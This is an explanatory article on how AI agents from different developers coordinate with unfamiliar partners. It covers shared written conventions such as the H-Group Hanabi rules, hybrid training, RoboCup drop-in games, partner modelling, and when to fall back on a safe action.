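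In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the text lowered the average score for programs from different models playing together from 9.53 to 7.10, below the 8 that the safe fallback guarantees. Gemini's and DeepSeek's programs now scored exactly 8 when playing with themselves, which suggests that they had switched to the fallback, while Grok's and Claude's still scored 9.67. The text led models to abandon the alphabetical code that most programs already shared, and those models did not all choose the same replacement.

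### A shorter text from an automatic search

Hayler and colleagues then had a program search for a better text. It used only two games, cat and dog and Brittle Bridge, and worked as follows:

1. GPT-5.4 writes five one-sentence candidates.
2. For each candidate, a model acting as a critic checks a set of programs by Grok 4.1 Fast and revises those that don't comply. It judges each player's half separately, because that half will have to work with a stranger's.
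3. The search pairs the revised programs and records their average score in each game.
4. It picks one of the leading candidates, and GPT-5.4 adds, removes or rewrites a sentence.
5. If the new text beats the old one in a quick test on one game, the search tests it fully on both. It keeps the text unless another candidate is at least as good in both games and better in one.

The last two steps ran 20 times. The winning text is about two-thirds shorter than the original. It recommends actions that would still be reasonable if the partner interpreted the situation in any of several plausible ways, and warns against actions that depend on the partner guessing "one specific unstated rationale". It directs the agent to consider what else its partner might think, instead of whether another convention could do the same job.

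The text found by the search transferred to some new settings. When Grok chose its moves during play, this text helped it more than the handwritten version did, even though the search had used only programs. The text also slightly improved cross-play between programs from different models, but for models other than Grok, it did not improve cross-play between separate programs from the same model. Neither text raised scores in a small version of Hanabi. Hayler and colleagues think searching over more games would produce a text that works more widely.

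### Missed conventions

The handwritten text hurt performance most in the ad hoc conventions game. Players have ten rounds to form a code in that game, but those given the text paid to reveal the answer every time. Grok's average fell by almost half, even though the failures this was meant to prevent had occurred in only 4% of games. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination, but they prefer it to relying on a convention that the partner doesn't share, which can fail badly.

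Agents can sometimes avoid both problems. In the version with scrambled signals, Gemini 3 Pro planned for Alice to match each button to one lever throughout the game. Bob would take the certain 0.5 in the first round, then see which lever was correct and learn what the signal meant. If they earned 10 in each of the other nine rounds, they would finish with 90.5. Bob can learn either code, but the handwritten text would apparently forbid this plan because Alice could swap her buttons.

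A better text might allow an arbitrary signal if the partner can learn its meaning before relying on it, but it would also have to specify how Alice teaches the code. Grok's Alice presses each button once in the first two rounds, regardless of which lever is correct, so Gemini's Bob could learn the wrong meaning from her.

### The H-Group conventions

The best-tested specific conventions come from H-Group, a community of Hanabi players that publishes its conventions online, sorted into levels by experience. Level 1 covers the basics. According to H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, each hint normally focuses on one card, even if it points to several. To interpret a hint, a player needs these rules:

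- The "chop" is the oldest card that no hint has pointed to, and it is the card the player will normally discard next.
- If the hint points to the chop, the chop is the focus. Otherwise, the focus is the newest of the cards that the hint points to for the first time.
- A play hint means that the player should play the focus card. A save hint means that the player should keep it.
- A save hint is allowed only for a card on the chop, and only if it is a 5, a 2 or the last remaining copy of a card the team needs.
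- Under the Good Touch Principle, the other cards that a hint points to should also be useful eventually.

One of the worked examples that Chirra and colleagues used shows how the rules fit together. The stacks have reached red 3, yellow 4, green 3, blue 3 and purple 2, and neither player has any hinted cards. Alice gives Bob the hint "4", which points only to the second-oldest of his five cards. He can reason as follows:

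1. The card is a 4 of some colour.
2. His chop is his oldest card. The hint doesn't point to it, so this is a play hint.
3. The card can't be the yellow 4, which the team has already played. It can't be the purple 4 either, because that needs a purple 3 first and no hinted card could be one.
4. It must therefore be the red, green or blue 4. All three are playable, so he can play it without knowing its colour.

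Without the conventions, Bob would know only that the card is a 4. If the yellow 4 on the table is the only one he can see, nine are left and six of them are playable, so playing the card would lose a life a third of the time.

The answer changes if the hint points to Bob's oldest card and a purple 4 is in the discard pile. Alice might then be trying to save the last purple 4, so Bob can't safely play the card until he rules that out. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs records both possible meanings of the hint in such cases.

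People get more from hints than the literal meaning. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) covers 425 online games in which people played 9,017 cards. The plays failed about 26 percentage points less often than the literal hints and the visible cards would predict. A partner who tends to hint playable cards would also produce a gap, so the gap doesn't prove that the players shared a convention. The site's community publishes its conventions, so these players probably use them more than casual players do.

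### Can agents follow the written conventions?

Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents a fixed copy of the Level 1 text, including worked examples. They paired the agents' programs with the Will-Hanabi bot, which members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow these conventions. The bot scores 21.05 when paired with itself.

| Agent | Score with the bot, without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
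| Ordinary self-play (independent PPO) | 3.96 | – |
| High-entropy training | 4.41 | – |
| Off-belief learning, four levels | 5.19 | – |
| Off-belief learning, six levels | 5.56 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.80 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.13 | 10.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.02 | 12.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 |

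The trained agents scored about 24 with themselves but only 4 to 6 with the bot. Claude Fable 5.1's programs did much better even without the text, perhaps because the model had already learned something about how people play. With the text, they came within a point of the bot's own score. This is good evidence that a written convention can work across developers, because the bot's developers took no part in the study and coded the conventions themselves. But the evidence comes from only one bot, which follows the text closely.

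The text also made new kinds of teamwork possible, such as a three-player move called a finesse. Alice gives a hint about a card in Cathy's hand that isn't playable yet. Bob, who plays next, infers that he holds the card that must be played first and plays it, even though he has had no hint about it. Cathy then plays hers. GPT-6 Astra's programs never completed a finesse without the text, but completed 32% of the available ones with it, compared with 48% for the bot.

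Weaker models had trouble turning the text into a working program. In self-play, GPT-5.6 Luna's programs scored 13.82 without the text and 1.54 with it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also lost about five points in self-play, although both did better with the bot. Developers who agree on a detailed text therefore need to check that all their models can use it.

The benefit was much less consistent with the AH2AC2 bots, which learned from more than 147,000 games between people. With these bots, the text raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 15.53 to 16.92 but lowered Claude Fable 5.1's from 19.34 to 18.17. The people in the training games probably did not all play strictly by Level 1.

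### Combining a written policy with self-play

Even with the text, the programs written by the best two models scored only about 22 in self-play, some way below the best trained agents. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is because it is hard to write code that tracks everything a long series of moves implies. A neural network can learn to do this over billions of practice steps, but ordinary training gives it no way to follow a text.

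Their hybrid method therefore trains a network in self-play while encouraging it to act like a program written from the text. Training minimises

*L*(θ) = *L*_SP(θ) + λ *L*_CE(θ), where *L*_CE(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(*a*_code | τ) ].

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and *L*_SP is the usual self-play objective. The second term is a penalty. In each position, *a*_code is the action the program would take, and π_θ(*a*_code | τ) is the probability that the network gives that action after the history τ. λ is 0.2, so the penalty is about 0.14 if the network gives the program's action a probability of 50%, and about 0.92 if it gives it 1%. The network can still depart from the program when this raises the score enough to outweigh the penalty.

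| Agent | Self-play | Inter-seed cross-play | AH2AC2 bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs, with the text | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs, with the text | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1 | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

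The hybrids used high-entropy training for the self-play part. Their self-play scores barely dropped, and their scores with the Will-Hanabi bot rose by more than 17 points, slightly above what that bot scores when paired with itself. They also had the highest scores with the AH2AC2 bots.

The advantage did not hold for larger teams. With five players, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 20.91 with the Will-Hanabi bot, while the hybrid based on them scored 20.03. The extra training may have moved the network away from some of the conventions.

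Earlier methods made less use of the text or needed more work. Hu and Sadigh's InstructRL (2023) used a language model's preferences to steer training towards simple hint conventions. Bredell and colleagues (2025) gave a learning agent extra actions based on H-Group's conventions, but had to code the conventions by hand. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues put the Level 1 rules in a language model's prompt and had the model choose every move. This needs no special code, but it is slow and expensive because the model has to interpret the rules again on each turn, whereas a coding agent interprets them once, when it writes the program.

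### Half a convention

Agents can also fail because they know only part of a convention. Hayler and colleagues describe a game that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 played together in their small version of Hanabi, which has three colours, three ranks and a single life. The yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, which was now useless. An earlier hint had identified that card as a 1. GPT-5.2 had also just drawn a playable red 1.

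Gemini hinted "1" again, which pointed to both cards. Its reasoning was that the earlier hint had already identified the older 1, so this one would draw attention to the new one. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would hint only useful cards, so it treated both as playable and played the older one. That card was the useless yellow 1, so the team lost its only life and scored zero.

GPT-5.2 was applying the Good Touch Principle, which many people use, but Gemini wasn't. GPT-5.2 also assumed that the older card should come first, which they had not agreed on. If both had followed H-Group's rule about focus, GPT-5.2 would have played the red 1, because it was the only newly hinted card. The Good Touch Principle alone was worse than no convention, because it made GPT-5.2 confident about a card that could have been useless.

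### What should the text contain?

**Definitions.** The two agents would have needed to agree on what "useful" means. Board Game Arena, a website for playing board games, has a list of Hanabi conventions in which every hinted card "will be playable at some point", but not necessarily now. Words for position also need defining. H-Group's focus rule refers to the "left-most" new card, meaning the newest, but Hayler and colleagues' game listed the newest card last. An agent that applied the rule literally to that list could pick the oldest new card.

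Two rules can apply to the same hint and give different answers. In an example from H-Group's *Part 1*, a player has four 1s to play. One rule is to start with a 1 drawn during the game, and another is to start with the chop. *Part 1* specifies that the chop takes precedence. Otherwise, the player and the partner could each follow a valid rule and expect a different card.

H-Group warns readers that its cheat sheet leaves out edge cases, so an agent that has only the cheat sheet may act differently from one that has the full text. For example, *Level 12* covers a case in which a 2 needs saving but every player already holds a hinted 2. Any player who hints the 2 might be hinting a duplicate of their own, which would break the Good Touch Principle. The full text includes a rule for who should take that risk, because otherwise everyone might leave it to someone else.

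Worked examples are useful because a model can explain a rule and still misapply it. When Chirra and colleagues tested four models on Level 1 without showing them the text, the models earned 83% to 89% of the points for explaining the conventions but only 42% to 75% for applying them to examples. Developers could test their agents on a set of examples with agreed answers to check whether they interpret the text the same way.

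The blogger vEnhance quotes a Hanabi strategy document's warning not to treat conventions as laws. Experienced players may know when to break a convention, but two language models could disagree about when to do so. Chirra and colleagues instructed agents to assume shared meanings but to allow for differences in tactics, attitudes to risk and tie-breaking where the conventions leave a choice open.

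Developers who agree to use the H-Group conventions also need to agree on which version. In its *Learning Path*, H-Group asks newer players to tell the group which level they want before a game starts, and Board Game Arena can display each table's chosen convention. H-Group also invites other groups to pick out the strategies they like, and it accepts contributions to its website, so two developers who copy the site on different days may get different rules. Chirra and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every agent the same fixed copy. Rival developers would need to do the same, and to update all their agents together if they changed the text.

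## What should an agent do when its partner may not follow the convention?

Even if developers keep a shared text up to date, their agents may meet an older robot that has a previous version, or one from a company that never adopted the text. An agent can then try to work out what its partner does, form a new convention with it, or take the safe fallback. The best choice depends mainly on how likely the partner is to share the convention and how much harm a misunderstanding would do.

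### Ad hoc teamwork

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenge AI researchers to build an agent that works well with teammates it has never met. They compare the problem to strangers in a park who all rush to help an injured cyclist but don't know who has a phone or who can give first aid. Rescue robots from several countries could have the same problem after an earthquake, because their makers never had the chance to write a locker-room agreement.

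To compare two candidate agents, Stone and colleagues propose the following test:

1. Choose a task and a team that can do it.
2. Remove one member of the team at random.
3. Put each candidate in the empty place in turn, and record the team's score.
4. Repeat this with many tasks and teams, and add up the scores.

An agent that works brilliantly with its own copies can do badly on this test, because it has to improve somebody else's team.

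The standard method is to give the agent a set of partner types and a good response to each. Du and colleagues describe an agent that classifies a new teammate from its actions and then chooses a policy that suits that type. The agent can classify the teammate with Bayes' rule, by multiplying the probability of each type by the chance that a partner of that type would have acted as this one did.

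Suppose Alice and Bob play the cat and dog game for several rounds, and Bob learns which animal it was after each round. He considers three types of Alice. Two use a code but make a mistake 5% of the time, and the third uses the light at random. In the first round, the light is on and the animal turns out to be a dog.

| Type of Alice | Probability before | Chance of "on" for a dog | Product | Probability after |
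|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On" means cat | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| "On" means dog | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.5, so Bob divides each by 0.5 to get the new probabilities. Before this round, a guess would have earned him 0 on average, so he should have taken the certain 0.5. If the light is on again in the second round, the probability of a dog is 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.76 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50, or about 82%. Guessing "dog" now earns about 6.5 on average.

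The calculation can mislead Bob if his list of types doesn't include one that describes Alice. If she reverses her code every round, for example, none of the three types fits her, and Bob's confident guess will probably be wrong. His probabilities still add up to 1, so he can't tell from them that the right type is missing. A developer could have the agent return to the fallback when its partner repeatedly acts in ways that are unlikely under every type.

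A partner may also learn, which gives the agent a reason to teach it. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which a teacher and a learner take turns choosing among three slot machines. The teacher knows what each machine pays on average. The learner can't use the best one, and always picks whichever of the other two has paid more on average so far. Suppose the machines pay 10, 8 and 5 on average, but the learner avoids the middle one after an unlucky result. The teacher gives up 2 on average by playing the middle machine instead of the best one. If one good result changes the learner's choice, the team gains an average of 3 each time the learner plays, so teaching is worthwhile even if the learner has only one turn left.

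### Partners from self-play and partners built for strangers

Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination can call for different actions in the same game. In the lever game, nine levers give a higher reward than the remaining one. Treutlein and colleagues showed that the remaining lever is the best choice with partners designed to play with strangers, while one of the nine is best with partners trained through self-play.

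An agent may not know which kind of partner it has. There may be a probability *z* that the partner was built for strangers, and otherwise it is a self-play partner that always pulls one particular lever of the nine better ones. The odd lever then earns 0.9*z* on average, and any particular better lever earns (1 − *z*)/9. The odd lever earns more when *z* is above 1/9.1, or about 11%, so the agent should pull it even if self-play partners are several times as common as partners built for strangers.

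If the game has more than one round and the agent can see which lever its partner pulled, it can do better by copying that choice from the second round on. A self-play partner always pulls the same lever, so the agent earns 1 in each of those rounds.

### Robot soccer with unknown teammates

The largest tests of ad hoc teamwork on physical robots took place at RoboCup. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) describes games between teams of five robots, in which each robot on a team normally came from a different institution. From 2013 to 2015, 30 organisations made 56 entries, and their robots played 38 games.

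The robots were all the same model, the NAO, and followed nearly the same rules as in the main competition. They could also exchange messages in a standard format, an advantage over agents with no communication channel. By 2015 each message included the robot's position, its estimate of the ball's position, its destination, and its intended role. But nobody assigned the roles. The first robot to enter its own penalty area counted as the goalkeeper, so a team could end up with no goalkeeper or with several robots trying to do the job. The organisers asked participants not to plan together, and announced the line-ups only between half an hour and a few hours before each game.

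Organisers sometimes had to remove conventions that the entrants already shared. *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulated challenge in which teams had seven players instead of the usual eleven. Most entrants had built on the same published code, and its formations for eleven players would have coordinated them automatically.

A robot's score combined its teams' results with marks from human judges, because a good teammate can be on a losing side. In 2014 the judges gave up to four points for a sensible pass and up to three for receiving one, and took away two for pushing a teammate. In 2015 their marks counted twice as much as the results. But the judges were often unsure how to apply the criteria, and Genter and colleagues think the marks only loosely reflected teamwork.

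The results depended heavily on luck. In one of the 2013 simulated leagues, entrants played seven games. When MacAlpine and colleagues later replayed the contest over 4,200 games, the entrant that had finished last of nine came third.

The standard message format did not ensure that robots sent useful information. In 2013 it was optional, and in another simulated league only MacAlpine and colleagues' entry used it. It became compulsory for the physical robots in 2014, but nobody checked that they complied, and some robots sent nothing or left parts of the message blank. In 2015 software kept robots off the field until they were sending complete messages.

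The software could not check whether the messages were true. Many robots misjudged their own position, so they reported the ball in the wrong place. Of the 19 entrants that explained how they used messages in 2015, seven ignored everything they received and three tested whether it was plausible. B-Human's robots, for example, compared each teammate's reports of the ball with what they saw themselves, and trusted a teammate after several reports matched.

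Robots rarely tried to pass in any of the three years. In 2015, five entrants had their robots only look for the ball and kick it towards the goal. A robot with that strategy came fifth out of 27, but entrants that wrote special behaviour for playing with strangers generally did better.

Skill with familiar teammates poorly predicted success with strangers. UNSW Australia won the main competition in 2015 but came ninth in the drop-in competition. Across all entrants that year, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.36. Luck probably explains part of the mismatch, because each robot was scheduled for only seven or eight drop-in games.

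The five best drop-in robots also formed a team to play the champions of the main competition. In 2014 they lost 4–2, a respectable result against opponents who had let in one goal in seven games. In 2015 they lost 5–0. Several robots went for the ball at once, and none consistently stayed in attack or defence. Genter and colleagues suggest that the robots' makers may have programmed them to be wary of teammates, so the robots could not adjust to capable ones.

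Methods based on partner types would have been hard to use in these games because the robots had no practice period with their teammates and had to learn from limited, noisy information during play. The robots also looked identical, so they couldn't easily tell which teammate they were seeing.

### Training with varied partners

Developers can train an agent with many different partners instead of writing a list of partner types by hand. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes one common method, fictitious co-play. Developers train several self-play teams from different seeds and save copies of each from the beginning, middle and end of its training. They then train a new agent with all these copies, so that it meets beginners and experts with a range of habits.

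An agent trained with this method may learn only the conventions it meets. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a two-round game with ten equally good levers. The researchers trained an agent with five partners, each of which always pulled a different lever, then tested it with ten partners that covered all the levers.

| Training method | Score with training partners | Score with test partners |
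|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 |
| With relabelled levers | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 |

The two numbers in each sum are the average rewards for the first and second rounds. The ordinary agent learned to copy its partner in the second round only if the partner had pulled one of the five familiar levers. Hammond and colleagues' method randomly relabels the levers in each training game, so the agent's partners pull every lever over the course of training, and the agent learns to copy whichever one its partner pulls.

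Other-play also relabels the problem, but it trains all the agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. Symmetry-breaking augmentation trains one agent to recognise more conventions and leaves its partners' conventions unchanged. In Hanabi, shuffling the colours can turn six training partners into as many as 720. With six partners trained by the Simplified Action Decoder, the augmentation raised the average score with unfamiliar partners of the same kind from 13.09 to 15.40.

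The agents did not improve with every kind of partner. Because colour hints could mean anything during training, the agents learned to give fewer of them. This hurt their scores with agents trained by off-belief learning, which often need to know a card's colour before they play it. The method also works only if the developers know the problem's symmetries.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee et al., 2026) describes a way to create varied training partners without a list of symmetries. During training, the program picks certain situations, such as a cook standing in a particular corridor, and penalises the partners for approaching them. The partners have to find another way to do the task, and different penalties lead to different habits. The main agent trains in the original game with these partners and with copies of itself. The program gradually stops penalising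 situations that are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate, because partners that avoided them would be too incompetent to teach the agent much.

In one test, four agents start in the same cell of a grid and must go to four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Teams trained with state blocking scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. Teams trained with fictitious co-play scored 987 in self-play and 236 in cross-play.

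In the original Overcooked, state blocking raised the cross-play score in Coordination Ring to 316, compared with 175 for the best other method tested. In Counter Circuit, it raised the score to 168, compared with 107 for the best other method, but this was still far below its self-play score of 246. In tests with forty people, agents trained with state blocking had the highest average scores in all five kitchens and collided with people least often.

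Kang and colleagues chose the size of the penalty and the number of blocked situations separately for each environment, and the results depended on both. A developer who does not know what tasks an agent will face cannot tune the method this way.

### Identifying the partner's type

An agent trained with many partners may settle on a compromise that works moderately well with all of them. Ni and colleagues try to avoid this by training several specialists and choosing between them during play:

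1. Train ten self-play teams with different extra rewards, so that they develop different habits.
2. Measure how similar each pair of teams is, by dividing their cross-play score by their average self-play score.
3. Group similar teams together, and train one specialist to work with each group.
4. During a game, use neural networks to predict what the partner intends to do, such as pick up an onion. One network has learned from all the groups, and each of the others has learned from one group.
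5. Use the specialist for the group whose network agrees most closely with the general one.

In six of seven kitchens in a fully visible version of Overcooked, this method did at least as well as a single agent trained with all ten teams. When the cooks could see only part of the kitchen, it did so in all seven. Its advantage in the Counter Circuit kitchen grew as Ni and colleagues increased the number of training teams from 5 to 75.

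The method begins with a random specialist because it needs evidence before it can choose well. If the first move matters most, that evidence could come too late. The method also depends on a list of possible intentions, and if the list is too coarse, different strategies can look the same. The unfamiliar partners in these tests had the same kind of training as the familiar ones, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform with partners from a different developer.

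### Forming a convention during play

Two agents that meet repeatedly can also form their own convention. Treutlein and colleagues describe a method that Boutilier published in 1999, in which agents choose at random among the best actions until their choices fit together. They can then repeat that combination whenever they are in the same situation.

When two agents choose at random among *m* equally good options, *m* of the *m*² possible pairs of choices match, so the chance of a match in each round is 1/*m*. They therefore need *m* rounds on average to get their first match. With ten levers, the average is ten rounds, but there is about a 1% chance that they still haven't matched after 44. With three agents, the average rises to 100 rounds because all three have to choose the same lever.

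If the agents can see each other's choices, they can do much better. After a mismatch on levers 3 and 7, both can ignore the other eight levers and choose at random between these two. They then match half the time. The average wait, counting the first round, is

1 + 2(1 − 1/*m*) = 3 − 2/*m*,

which is 2.8 rounds for ten levers and never more than three. This also works with a partner that always pulls the same lever. If the agent always copied its partner's last choice instead, it would match such a partner in the second round, but two agents that did this would keep swapping levers forever.

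Forming a convention is worthwhile only if the agents will play together for long enough. In the original lever game, the odd lever earns 0.9 every round. Agents that choose among the nine better levers until they match earn nothing for eight rounds on average and then earn 1 per round, so they earn more in total only if they play more than about 80 rounds. If they narrow their choice to two levers after the first mismatch, they lose fewer than two rounds on average, and 18 rounds are enough.

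These figures assume that both agents follow the same procedure, including repeating a choice after it succeeds. This procedure is also a convention, though strangers are more likely to share it than a preference for lever 3. Some of the coding agents in OvercookedV2 depended less on which methods their partners used, because they considered several explanations for a partner's behaviour or changed their signals until the partner responded.

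### When is the safe fallback better?

An agent over-coordinates if it acts on a convention that its partner doesn't share, and under-coordinates if it takes the safe fallback when a convention would have worked. The all-star robots of 2015 may have under-coordinated because their makers expected unreliable teammates. Written principles that discourage arbitrary signals can also lead language models to under-coordinate.

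Let *W* be the reward if the partner shares the convention, *L* the average reward if it doesn't, and *S* the reward for the fallback, which lies between them. If the partner shares the convention with probability *p*, acting on it earns *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is more than *S* when

*p* > (*S* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

Here *S* − *L* is the loss from over-coordinating, and *W* − *S* is the loss from under-coordinating. If the two losses are equal, the agent should use the convention when the partner is more likely than not to share it. If the loss from over-coordinating is three times the loss from under-coordinating, *p* has to be above 3/4.

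| Situation | *W* | *L* | *S* | Use the convention if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob guesses which of four numbers Alice is signalling, or declines to guess | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 33% |
| Alice uses the light in the cat and dog game, or removes the barrier | 10 | −10 | 5 | 75% |
| A robot takes a blind corner at full speed, or slows down | 10 | −1,000 | 8 | 99.8% |

The number game comes from Ni and colleagues. A right guess earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. If Bob doesn't know the code, he still guesses right a quarter of the time, so *L* is −0.5. The robot's payoffs are invented, but they illustrate why an agent should slow down when a collision would be very damaging, even if almost every partner follows the rule.

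The threshold is lower if the agents will meet again. Suppose that they have *n* rounds left and that one attempt will reveal whether the partner shares the convention. If it does, the agent uses the convention in every round, and otherwise it takes the fallback from the second round on. Trying the convention is then better than always taking the fallback when

*p* > (*S* − *L*) / [(*S* − *L*) + *n*(*W* − *S*)].

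Over ten rounds of the cat and dog game, the threshold falls from 75% to 23%, because Alice risks one bad round for the chance of ten good ones. For the robot at the corner, it falls only to 98%. That robot would do better to learn about its partner by watching it, or by testing the convention where a mistake would do little harm.

An agent also has to consider whether its partner trusts it to follow the convention. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that Bob has the code for the light, and expects him to guess wrong if he doesn't. Signalling then earns her 6 on average, more than the 5 she would get by removing the barrier. But Bob may have the code and doubt that Alice does. If that doubt would make him take the certain 0.5 in a fifth of the cases where he has the code, her average falls to about 4.5, and she should remove the barrier. Two agents that both have the convention can therefore fail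 to use it because neither is sure enough that the other has it.
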